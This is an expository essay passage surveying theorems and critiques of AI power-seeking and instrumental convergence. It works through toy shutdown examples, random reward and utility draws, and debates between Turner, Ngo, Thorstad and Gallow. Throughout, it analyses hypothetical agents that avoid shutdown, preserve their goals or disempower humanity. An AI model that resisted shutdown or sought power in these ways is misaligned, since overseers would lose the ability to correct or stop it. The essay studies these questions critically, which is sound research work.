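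Unlike the paperclip maximiser, the robot doesn't accumulate anything. Once it is in the library, no further action can improve its score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove this, and in a world like the robot's it depends on what resources do. If a key opens six more rooms, there are ten possible final states, and the robot fetches the key in 60% of draws. But suppose the final states differ in the number of coins the robot is holding, from none to nine, and it can pick up or drop coins freely before it settles down. The robots that stay on are then equally likely to want each number of coins. They end up with 4.5 on average, and only one in ten wants all nine.

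The paperclip maximiser wants more because its utility is a sum over all places and times. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines an older model with this feature, the Bit Universe of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Its regions contain bits that are fresh, spent or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a fresh bit into a disordered one, and can use that unit to make a spent bit fresh again. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the weighted number of fresh bits, added up over time. It therefore strips regions with low weights to improve those with high ones. If there are ten regions with independent random weights and people live in one of them, that region has the highest weight in only one draw out of ten. In the other nine, the agent has a reason to strip it for as long as a better region has spent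 bits left. Only the ten weights are random here, and the agent seeks more because its utility adds up fresh bits.

The household robot looks harmless partly because it can only choose where to stand. An agent that doesn't accumulate may still be dangerous if the states describe more than its own location. Suppose each of the 1,024 patterns on the earlier panel of ten light switches has an independent random value. An agent that controls every switch sets the highest-valued pattern and leaves it alone. If somebody's life depends on all ten switches being on, they survive in one draw out of 1,024. If the states described every atom on Earth and the agent could arrange them all, the arrangement it valued most would almost certainly have no people in it.

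The count also depends on how we divide up the states, as it did when we split the courier's lateness into hours, days and weeks. Suppose the robot can shut down with its arm in any of six positions, and we treat these as separate states with independent rewards. There are now nine final states, and some form of shutdown is best in two-thirds of draws.

Thorstad turns this into an objection. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between states but does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough to contain copies of everything available elsewhere, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Accepting this would mean that such agents are easy to make harmless. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that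 the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states on which the conclusion about shutdown was based.

An active machine can bring about many more distinct situations than one that is off, so a defender could argue that we didn't choose the division arbitrarily. But this only matters if the agent cares about the differences between those situations. A cleaning robot that wants a clean floor has no preference between most of the situations it could bring about.

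### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2024) also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that we know only to be rational, and asks which of its choices we could predict better than by guessing. He has doubts about the random draw, since training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he accepts it for the sake of argument.

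Gallow assigns values to complete ways the world could turn out, including the agent's own acts, so his outcomes are closer to whole histories than to the states of Turner and colleagues. The values are independent of one another, have the same average and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. If the agent has only two possible acts, each is therefore equally likely to be the better one, for the same reason that half of the randomly drawn couriers took the road.

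With three or more acts, a first bias appears, in favour of acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, while each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes, and all five outcomes are different. If we draw their values from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best in 36.6% of draws, and each coin toss is best in 31.7%. An average of two random values tends to lie closer to the middle than a single value, so it is less often the highest or the lowest. If the other two acts each spread their probability evenly over a hundred outcomes, the certain act would be best in about 48% of draws.

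The bias can't rule out any act. Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, or 12.5% for four acts, as long as no outcome can result from more than one of them. This is because an act beats any given rival with probability 1/2, and if it has beaten some rivals, its value is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the next.

Gallow finds another bias when the agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose it is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes have independent random values, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent waits nine times out of ten. The household robot faces the same kind of choice between shutting down and driving to the junction, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that the agent tends to keep its options open.

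But an agent that keeps its options open may still risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most two rounds, and each way the game can end has its own normally distributed value. An agent that picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it takes the safe option immediately in about 36% of draws and plays roulette at least once in the other 64%. Roulette is favored because more plans begin with it, and random desires don't tend to rank the outcomes in which the agent dies below the others.

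The third bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will certainly choose a. In Gallow's model, "a with old desires" and "a with new desires" are different outcomes. Keeping its desires gives the agent the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one, so it keeps them in two-thirds of random draws. Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the wider claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent isn't irrational just because it drops a goal, since afterwards it no longer has the goal that its choice frustrated. This objection doesn't change the result for an agent that ranks its possible futures by its current desires.

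Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence. He points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. Staying on could have a similar drawback for the household robot. If it loses 0.1 in reward at every step it stays on, perhaps because it has to keep guarding its switch, shutdown is best in 35% of draws instead of 25%. With a thousand rooms instead of three, shutdown is still best in just over 10% of draws, and adding more rooms can't bring that below 10%.

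Some people have told Gallow that such costs would be small for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs small assumes that we already know something about the agent's desires.

A critic of Gallow's draft objected that the even odds between two plans are irrelevant. Any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one, but nearly all the plans that turn out best may still begin in the same way. For example, the household robot's four destinations are equally likely, but three of the four routes start at the junction. If every plan were equally likely to be best and seven out of eight began with improving technology, seven out of eight agents would start that way. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what randomly drawn desires would lead to in the critic's example, only about what he had proved.

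The disagreement is therefore mostly about the decisions an AI would face. Gallow has a probability distribution over desires but not over decisions, and he knows of no natural one for decisions. If resources and technology usually open up more possibilities than they close off, the second bias he describes favours them. He doubts that it would also favour getting rid of people, because other agents often force one to make decisions, and a world without them might offer fewer choices.

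### From a tendency to a catastrophe

Even a strong tendency to seek power wouldn't show that an AI would seek power over everyone. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad, like Gallow, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue, and adds that the argument for existential risk needs an even stronger claim, that agents with many different goals would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

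In his view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues support only weaker claims than this. An AI's avoidance of shutdown would explain why we couldn't switch it off if it were already trying to take over, but doesn't show that it would try to take over. Because POWER depends on the agent's goals, an agent that values being off above everything may even have the most POWER when it shuts down.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had chosen them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If helping is the best of the four acts and we rearrange their moral values at random, another act comes out best three times out of four. But we don't conclude from this that a reasonably decent person will probably harm her. Thorstad adds that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence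 wouldn't understand why disempowering people is wrong.

Turner had answered a similar point in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by saying that an AI may well know what we want without being motivated to do it. This is clearly right about an agent with a random reward function. The household robot could know that its owner wants it in the kitchen and still go to the library. But Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that the agent's motives are like a random draw, and Turner's answer shows only that an AI can know what we want without being motivated to do it, not how often this happens.

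Christian Tarsney gives a more favourable assessment in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), using a general decision-theoretic framework. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has at least some truth, but may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. If one door leads to the kitchen and the library and another leads only to the kitchen, the first clearly gives the robot more power. If the second door leads to the cellar instead, neither set of rooms contains the other, and counting rooms brings back the question of how to divide them up. Ranking is easier when one option gives the agent control over nearly everything, because that option includes almost all the others.

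In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends his earlier criticism of the theorems to the other leading defences of instrumental convergence. He argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of the thesis, which none of these defences establishes.

### Optimal policies and trained agents

Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection to the theorems in an online discussion with Turner: he thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He argued that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation. If evolution had produced the optimal human, we would presumably be born knowing enormous amounts, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet that lists the right answer for every situation, which is different from skill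 even though the two look the same in very simple cases.

Turner replied that physicists start with idealised objects and add the complications later. Results about optimal agents are easier to prove, and one can then ask whether the same reasons apply to less capable agents. If some option is better than shutdown under most reward functions, a reasonably intelligent agent should be able to notice this without finding the optimal policy. He also noted that researchers have proved some training algorithms eventually reach the optimal policy. Ngo answered that these proofs are for algorithms that store a separate entry for each state, and that hardly any carry over to the neural networks people actually use.

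An example in the 2021 paper shows how much an agent's limitations can matter. Suppose a door on the left leads to two rooms. A door on the right leads to one room that is easy to find, and to two more that the agent can reach only by choosing one exact action out of an astronomically large number. For an optimal agent, the right-hand door has a long-run POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand door 2/3. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the hidden rooms, so for that agent the right-hand door is worth only 1/2 and going left is better. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for such cases, based on the best policy the agent knows about.

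Turner's dissertation extends the theorems to "retargetable" decision-making procedures, roughly meaning that changing some parameter can redirect them from one result to another. Suppose a robot considers the four final states in random order and settles for the first with a reward above 0.5, or picks one at random if none is that good. This robot isn't optimal, but it still shuts down in only a quarter of draws, by the same symmetry as before. The theorems don't apply to a robot that turns left whatever its rewards, because it isn't retargetable. The dissertation also shows that the tendency grows stronger as more power is at stake. Turner predicted there that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

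This deals with the demand for perfect optimisation, but not with Ngo's other worry about where an agent's goals come from. Developers use the reward function during training, while instrumental convergence concerns what the finished agent wants, and the two may differ. Ngo thought that an agent that could already make long-term plans but had no goals would probably come to seek survival and resources if trained on a random reward function. A neural network that starts from random settings would be more likely to get stuck early in a mediocre routine and never develop anything we would call a goal. Training may also tend to produce agents that follow rules, and such agents could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power.

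Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that not listening had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan using their own utility function, defined over their own model of the world. The theorems don't establish whether training produces such agents, or whether their utility functions resemble any random draw.

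## Random values for whole histories

The household robot's random values were assigned to states, such as being off or being in the library. If values are assigned to whole histories instead, the tendency to avoid shutdown can become overwhelming or disappear, depending on whether a history includes the agent's own actions.

### Two keys and ten steps

Suppose a program presses one of two keys, left or right, at each of ten steps. If it presses right first, it stays connected to a screen that turns red after each later left press and blue after each later right press. If it presses left first, the screen goes blank for good. The program can still press the keys, but they no longer do anything. We can call this shutdown, and it is possible only at the first step.

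There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten presses. We give each a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the program carries out the sequence with the highest value. Of these sequences, 512 begin with left, so shutdown is best in half of all draws.

Now suppose the values depend only on what appears on the screen. The 512 sequences that begin with left share a single value because they all produce the same history, nine blank screens. The 512 that begin with right each produce a different history of red and blue screens. Each of the 513 histories is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best in about 0.2% of draws.

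The two programs also differ in how much they would lose if somebody forced them to shut down. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program that values sequences of presses still has 512 sequences to choose from after shutdown, and the best of these is worth on average only 0.001 less than the best of all 1,024. The program that values screens is left with the blank history and loses about 0.5 on average, so only that program has much reason to resist.

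### Why the first program looks random

In a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one history. If a history includes the actions, no two sequences lead to the same one. With independent values, every sequence is then equally likely to be the best. The program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making any particular list of ten presses, just as it would if it tossed a coin before each press. Someone who watches a single run without knowing the utility function can't tell whether the program is maximizing utility or tossing a coin, and the first nine presses don't help them predict the tenth.

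A second run would reveal the difference, because the program would repeat all ten presses, while a coin-tosser would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Obstructing the program would reveal much less. If the right key jammed at the fifth step, the program would switch to the best sequence still available, which would look as random as the old one.

Shah constructed a utility function to fit a robot that twitches. We started instead with a utility function that assigns random values to whole histories, and the resulting behavior was also twitching.

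### Turner's result for histories

In 2021 Turner extended his theorems from states to histories. He assumed finitely many actions, observations and time steps, and an agent that chooses optimally. In his main example, a program views a black-and-white image through a webcam for fifty steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips one particular pixel first, it loses all influence over what it sees afterward. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories remain possible if the program keeps control, compared with one if it doesn't.

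As with states, Turner counted rearrangements of a given function's values. If the 513 screen histories all have different values, 512 arrangements favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. If the values also depend on the key presses, staying on and shutting down have equally many histories, so equally many arrangements favour each. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such a function will tend to look like random twitching, with no instrumental convergence unless we make further assumptions.

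The result also covers partial losses of control. Suppose that starting with left disables the keys for only three steps, so the program can still choose the last six screens. It then has 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, compared with 512 if it starts with right, so left is the better start in one draw out of nine.

The strong tendency to stay on depends on shutdown making different actions indistinguishable in the agent's observations. Turner pointed out that if the agent's next observation includes its last action, a function of actions and observations becomes a function of observations alone. If the blank screen showed the last key pressed in one corner, there would be 1,024 different screen histories, and shutdown would again be best in half of draws. Much the same is true of an agent that sees the complete state of a world with reversible laws, because everything it does leaves a permanent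 trace.

Participants in an online discussion of the theorems considered a chatbot whose utility depends on the text of its conversation with a customer. If the text includes messages the chatbot writes after the customer closes the window, it loses no options when the customer leaves. Nothing in the world expands or restricts its ability to write, so it has no general reason to prefer one course of events to another. If only the messages that reach the customer count, the chatbot does lose options when the customer leaves.

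One reader of Turner's result recalled an experiment with chess programs that assigned random values to positions. A program that looked only one move ahead played random moves, but programs that looked further ahead consistently beat the others, apparently because they chose moves that gave their pieces more legal moves later on. A branch that leads to more positions is more likely to contain an extreme value.

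In 2023 Turner added a note calling his result technically correct but irrelevant in practice to making AI safe, for reasons similar to Ngo's objections.

### Chance events

Turner thought chance would probably not create an interesting tendency for functions of actions and observations, but he left the question open because the answer depends on how chance enters. Suppose that when the program stays on, the screen shows the result of a coin toss before the remaining nine presses, and this result is part of the history. The program can choose different presses for heads and tails, so staying on is worth the average of two numbers, each the best of 512 random values. Shutdown involves no coin, so it is worth the best of 512 random values.

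Shutdown is best in about 56% of draws if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in slightly less than half if they follow a normal distribution. With an even spread, the best of 512 values can't be much higher than usual but is occasionally much lower, and two such numbers are more likely than one to include a low one. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so large deviations in the best value are mostly upward, and having two such numbers makes a high one more likely. Gallow found a bias towards leaving less to chance, but it doesn't determine how often shutdown is best here, because the program chooses again after the toss.

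Counting histories can also mislead when chance determines which one occurs. Suppose the values depend only on the screen, and shutdown fills it with one of 512 equally likely patterns of static. Shutdown then has as many possible histories as staying on, but it is practically never best. The program can't choose the pattern, so shutdown is worth the average of 512 random values, while staying on is worth the best of 512. The relevant count is therefore the number of histories the program can choose between.

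### Adding structure to the function

In his earlier discussion with Ngo, Turner agreed that a utility function drawn evenly over histories of the universe might not lead to instrumental convergence. He expected reward functions to differ because they have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time, depend on observations, and reflect the agent's own viewpoint. The ten-step example lets us test these features separately. The table assumes that all random values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

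| What gets its own random value | How often shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Each sequence of ten key presses | 1/2 |
| Each key, added up over ten presses | 1/2 |
| Each list of nine screens | 1/513 |
| Each kind of screen at each step, added up | about 9% |
| Each kind of screen, added up over nine steps | 1/3 |
| The final screen only | 1/3 |

If rewards are given for key presses, adding them up over time doesn't change how often shutdown is best. Suppose each key has a single random reward, which the program earns at every press even when the keys are dead. The program then presses the better key all ten times, which is perfectly regular behaviour, but the left key is better in half of draws, and pressing it shuts the program down at the first step. If each key instead has a new random reward at every step, the presses look random again. Shutdown is still best half the time, because the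 program can earn the later rewards whether or not it shuts down, so only the rewards at the first step affect its decision.

Shah's construction showed that any policy can maximize total reward if we can choose the reward at every step freely. *A simple toy coherence theorem* avoids this by allowing nonzero rewards only for the final state.

Rewards that depend on observations do bring the tendency back. If red, blue and blank screens each have one random reward, the program compares nine blank screens with nine screens in the better colour, and shuts down only if blank is the best of the three. If the rewards change at every step, staying on becomes more attractive, because the program can pick the better colour each time and get an average reward of 2/3 per step, compared with 1/2 for a blank screen.

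Turner explained the tendency by arguing that rewards of this kind usually let the agent score repeatedly, for example by showing itself an input with a high reward. Because this works at many different times, the agent gets more reward by staying safe and continuing to do it. A program that keeps pressing the key for the better colour does this. Turner suspected that a warehouse-cleaning robot rewarded only for its observations would similarly get stuck looking at a wall that happened to score well.

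But the tendency is much weaker when rewards are added up than for arbitrary functions of screen histories, because a few numbers then determine the values of all 513 histories. Turner found the same in his webcam example. With a four-pixel image, a program that keeps control can end with any of 16 images, so if it cares about its long-run average reward, losing control is best in one arrangement out of 17. For arbitrary functions of observation histories, the odds against losing control being best multiply by four with each extra step. He inferred that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, might be far more dangerous with a random function of observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner would be with a random reward function.

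To see how the agent's viewpoint matters, suppose a program's screen shows a lamp in another room, which stays red if the program shuts down. If the rewards depend on the lamp itself, the program does equally well on or off whenever red is the better colour, which happens in half of draws. If they depend on the screen, a blank screen has its own reward, and the program strictly prefers to stay on in two-thirds of draws. The difference grows if somebody else would set the lamp to the better colour after shutdown. A program with rewards for the lamp would then lose nothing by shutting down, just as a paperclip maximiser can let a successor replace it, but a program with rewards for its screen would still prefer to stay on in two-thirds of draws.

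A designer can also use a function's dependence on actions deliberately. One proposal assigns zero to every history in which the agent disables its off switch, and assigns every other history a positive value that depends on the final state. An agent with this function won't itself disable the switch if it has any alternative. But the commenter who relayed the proposal noted that a function of actions and observations can't express the idea that people have control over the AI, because control depends on what would happen if they tried to intervene. The agent might also get somebody else to disable the switch.

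### The size of a lookup table

As we saw with the twitching robot, a table of independent responses to every history would soon be too large to build. The researcher who raised this objection with Shah expected such limits to keep real machines closer to caring about states. But a policy can be much smaller than the utility function it maximizes. With ten steps, a function that values every sequence of presses has 1,024 values, but the best sequence takes only ten bits to write down. With 300 steps, the function has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, and the best sequence takes 300 bits. In a deterministic world, the plan is easy to store even when the function is too large to fit in the universe. If the world is unpredictable, the policy grows as well, because the program needs a response to every history it might encounter.

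*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates that a table listing N inputs and N outputs, all different, needs at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits even with the best possible compression. For 1,000 inputs, this is about 21,900 bits. A program that computes its answers has a fixed length, however many inputs we test. So if a 10,000-bit program gives the right answer for all 1,000 inputs, it can't be a lookup table of this kind.

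That doesn't show that the program has a goal. A fixed response to every possible history can take little computation, just as the twitching robot's random number generator does. A reader of the essay mentioned hash functions, which are short calculations that scramble an input of any length into a number of fixed size. A robot could hash its history so far and press left if the result was even and right if it was odd.

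A program can use the same trick to easily compute a utility function, by scrambling a whole sequence of presses and using the resulting number as the sequence's value. With 300 steps there are too many sequences to compare, but the program could score a thousand random ones and carry out the best. About half of them would begin with left, which shuts the program down, so over many choices of the scrambling rule it would shut down about half the time. If it scrambled the list of screens instead, all the sequences beginning with left would share one value and the other 500 or so would have different ones, so shutdown would be best about one time in 500.

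So neither result in the ten-step example requires perfect optimisation. Turner and Tadepalli found that retargetable decision procedures tend to seek power even when the agent can't observe everything.

The objection about size does apply to the utility function itself, because assigning an independent random value to each 300-step history almost never produces a function short enough for a machine to store.

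## A utility function written by a short random program

No machine could store an independent value for every long history, so a utility function written into a machine needs a much shorter description. Arbital's entry *Random utility function* defines the term to include only formal, compact specifications. Its main example is the program draw described at the start. The probability of drawing a function U is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾, where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.

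The entry also rules out two other meanings of "random utility function". One is the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that exist. The other is a function that gives every distinguishable outcome its own value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which includes the independent draws we used for the household robot's rooms and the lists of key presses. Two writers who use the phrase may therefore mean very different kinds of draws.

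### How rare short descriptions are

Researchers call K(U) the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The same measure applies to anything a program can print. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a few lines of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

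Suppose we add ten more switches to the earlier panel, for a total of twenty. There are now 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. Even if a utility function only labels each outcome good or bad, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than a million bits, and each describes at most one function. So fewer than 1 in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ of the functions, a number with 14,623 digits, have a description that short. A million bits is less than 5% shorter than the complete list of labels.

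Under one possible rule, an outcome is good when the first switch is on. If we toss a coin for each outcome, the chance of getting exactly this rule is 1 in 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. If the shortest program for the rule has 40 bits, its weight in the program draw is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

We can also draw the program by tossing a coin once for each bit. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, note that this gives the same distribution as the formula, up to a constant factor. The machine has to detect when the program is complete, so no complete program may be the beginning of another. Without that rule the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length n, weighted 2⁻ⁿ each, would contribute a total of 1.

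### Blind search

An agent with a random utility function also has to find the outcomes that score well. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied search methods that try points one at a time, choosing each based on the values found so far. They proved that all such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. Hill climbing, which moves to the neighbouring point with the highest value, on average finds a maximum no sooner than hill descending, which moves to the one with the lowest.

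As the panel shows, if a coin toss decides each label, knowing that 500 patterns are good doesn't help us predict the 501st, so the order in which we try them makes no difference. If m of N patterns are the best and they are placed at random, any method needs (N + 1)/(m + 1) tries on average to find one. For a single best pattern among 1,048,576, this is about 524,000 tries.

Blind search can still be fast. If half the patterns are good, the same formula gives two tries. If each pattern has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of a thousand random tries is worth 0.999 on average. But the agent can't use the values it has seen to work out where the better patterns are.

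The theorem applies to methods that can only query the function's values, whereas an agent may be able to inspect its own utility function. This doesn't help with an independent draw, because the function almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full table, so inspecting it means reading the table. *Random utility function* excludes such functions because of this difficulty, saying that we couldn't optimise one even if somebody paid us. That claim is too strong for a panel of twenty switches, but reasonable when the outcomes are arrangements of all the matter within reach.

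Everitt and colleagues proved that some search methods beat others under the program draw if the set of points is large enough, but they also found that the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the set. This growth comes from functions that are 0 everywhere except at one point. On the panel, such a function takes only 20 bits for the position and a few more for the rule, and its values at the other points don't help locate that one. The practical loss may be tiny, since the constant of proportion can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search method that takes 100 bits to describe.

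An agent that could inspect this function would find the special point immediately, because the program contains its position. Other short functions are hard to optimise even for an agent that can inspect them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of making the SHA512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. This goal fits in a sentence, but the hash is 512 bits long, so an agent with no better method than trial and error would need about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts to reach zero once. The entry therefore claims only that agents can be as good at pursuing a goal as its difficulty allows. *Random utility function* likewise suggests that we might restrict the draw to functions that an agent could feasibly optimise.

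### What very short programs compute

We use a toy programming language for the panel to show what a randomly drawn program can look like. The language has only four instructions, and we toss a coin for each bit until the program is complete.

| Program | Utility function | Share of draws | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every pattern gets 0 | 1/2 | Anything at all |
| 10 | The number of switches that are on | 1/4 | Turns on all twenty |
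| 110, then 20 bits | 1 for the pattern those bits list, 0 for the rest | 1/8 | Sets that pattern |
| 111, then 1,048,576 bits | A separate label, 1 or 0, for each pattern | 1/8 | Sets any pattern labelled 1 |

In half of the draws, the agent has no preferences. The same problem arises in real programming languages, because a program that ignores its input and returns 0 is about as short as a program can be. *Random utility function* suggests changing the draw so that extremely simple programs don't get almost all of the probability. It also mentions programs that run forever without returning a number. We could discard these, but no general method can identify all of them, so nobody can calculate the exact probabilities.

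The last row shows that drawing a random program sometimes amounts to making an independent draw. This happens in one draw in eight here because the instruction to read a table is only three bits long. If that instruction were 30 bits long, any table at all would come up only about once in a billion draws.

These shares depend on the language. If we exchange the codes 0 and 111, half of draws give independent labels and only one in eight gives a constant function. A translation program lets any general-purpose language run programs written in another, so the complexity of a function differs between two such languages by at most the length of a translator. A 300-bit translator hardly matters for a function with a million-bit description. But random programs mostly produce functions with short descriptions, and 300 bits can raise or lower the weight of such a function by a factor of about 10⁹⁰.

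The paperclip goal is short partly because English has a word for paperclips. A program that receives only the positions of atoms would first have to define a bent piece of wire of the right size. Given the same input, a program that counts hydrogen atoms would be much shorter. A random program would therefore seldom count actual paperclips, and Arbital's claim is only about things as worthless as paperclips.

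### The moral equivalent of paperclips

The argument for that claim has five steps:

1. The draw favours functions with short programs.
2. A superintelligence with such a function brings about the best outcome it can reach, as measured by that function.
3. Everything that people value takes a long program to specify, so the function is almost certainly not one that ranks outcomes as we would.
4. If a function leaves out even a small part of what we value, the outcome it ranks highest is likely to be worth almost nothing to us.
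5. So nearly every random utility function has an optimum that is "the moral equivalent of paperclips", and an agent that pursues it is morally equivalent to a paperclip maximiser.

Another Arbital entry, *Complexity of value*, defends the third and fourth steps. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure. Attempts to reduce these to one another tend to fail. More freedom may make people happier, but an agent that wanted only happiness would do better to fill the world with brains that had maximum pleasure and no freedom.

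The entry also argues that we should expect no short formula for value, because most strings of 1,000 bytes have none. It says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, below 1 in 10²³, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But the comparison treats human values as a random string, and their common causes in evolution and culture might make them easier to compress.

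The entry acknowledges that, in an extreme case, a simple abstract computer with 100 internal states might pick out human values by rerunning evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one like ours. The entry sets this aside as impractical and monstrous, but the formula 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾ does not depend on how long a program runs or what it does along the way. A two-symbol computer of this size takes about 1,730 bits to write down. If one that picks out our values exists, their Kolmogorov complexity is not much more than that, however many pages we would need to set them out ourselves.

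A random draw would almost certainly miss the utility function that captures everything we value, even if that function were fairly simple. A function that takes 1,000 bytes to specify has a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and one that takes 1,730 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁷³⁰. Even if 50 bits were enough to specify our values, the weight would be only about one in 10¹⁵. The complexity of value is still very important to anyone who hopes to write the right function by hand.

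The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, because a function could differ from ours and still have an optimum in which people live well. *Complexity of value* responds that value is fragile. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, for example by arranging everything that makes a life go well except a conscious person to live it. This example is convincing, but other omissions would lose much less value, and most of us would accept the result if the missing bytes were about chamber music.

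The fourth step also assumes that the function has a definite preference about what happens to us. A constant function ranks a flourishing civilisation as high as anything else. A function that subtracts a point for every gold sphere more than a kilometre wide is already at its maximum, so the present world is one of its best attainable outcomes. An agent with this function might leave us alone or get rid of us in case we ever built such a sphere. *Random utility function* treats the attainable optimum as unique, but functions like these have a great many optima, some of them excellent for us.

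An agent can also reach a worthless outcome without behaving like a paperclip maximiser, as happened with the agent in its dark room. The agent that counts switches turns on all twenty and then has nothing more to do. If a program scores only the first word the agent prints, the agent prints the highest-scoring word and is finished.

Utility functions that add up a score without limit, like the paperclip maximiser's, may well be common among short programs. A program that applies the same test everywhere needs no code specifying where to stop, while adding a cap of 100 clips might take ten more bits, which would reduce the program's weight about a thousandfold. But a program that takes the highest score found anywhere, instead of the total, may be just as short, and an agent with that function needs only one perfect specimen. The proportion of sums among short programs depends on the programming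 language.

### Simple agents with complicated utility functions

In his online discussion with Turner, Ngo gave a reason to doubt that most utility functions lead to instrumental convergence. Suppose a noticeable share of an agent's actions are random. Any simple utility function will eventually fail to fit the agent's behavior, because the agent will randomly do something that the function ranks below an alternative. A function that does fit must be enormously complicated, and more so the longer the agent runs.

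For example, an agent might make a million choices between two actions and toss a coin for every tenth one. A function that ranks this exact behaviour above every other has to record 100,000 tosses, so it almost certainly needs about 100,000 bits. The agent itself needs only a few lines of code and a coin. A draw that favours simple utility functions would practically never produce a function that singles out this agent's behaviour, though the agent is among the simplest we could build. (A constant function fits the behaviour too, but it fits every other behaviour equally well.)

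One reader objected that randomness is complicated by definition, so an agent that acts randomly can't be simple. Ngo answered that the agent is simple if it has access to a source of random numbers, which ordinary programs can easily imitate. But this answer weakens his argument, because if a short program generates the numbers, Shah's construction yields a utility function only slightly longer than that program. The function is enormously complex only if the numbers are truly random, or if it can't refer to the agent's actions and how they come about.

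Another commenter said the complexity depends on what the utility function can take as input. If the description of the world includes a note saying "this action was generated randomly", a very short function can count the notes. Ngo replied that other agents would need other notes, such as an agent that follows moral rules or one that chooses its actions in alphabetical order. We would end up with notes for every possible way of thinking, and he thought it would be better to reason about those ways of thinking directly.

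The same commenter pointed out that random actions sometimes serve a simple goal. In rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent, an agent that wants to win as often as possible should throw at random. Ngo had meant randomness that serves no purpose, and he thought real randomness is rarely the best way to explore. He had also expected people to describe his agent as maximising a simple function while making a fixed percentage of its choices at random. Such descriptions raise the question of when something is worth treating as an agent, which matters for inferring goals from behaviour.

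The commenter eventually distinguished between two procedures. One starts with a simple utility function and asks what behaviour follows, and the other starts with simple behaviour and asks which utility function fits it. Arbital's draw is an example of the first. The second can lead to a completely different part of the space, as it does with Ngo's agent. The commenter thought the first was more relevant to smart robots, which choose their actions by working backwards from the results they want. Ngo agreed that this is why people worry about such robots, but said that the discussion should then be about agents that care about consequences, not utility functions in general.

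### Turner's conjecture

In his discussion with Ngo, Turner suggested, without proof, that if we weight computable utility functions by simplicity, the ones that lead to power-seeking "might have most of the measure", meaning most of the total probability.

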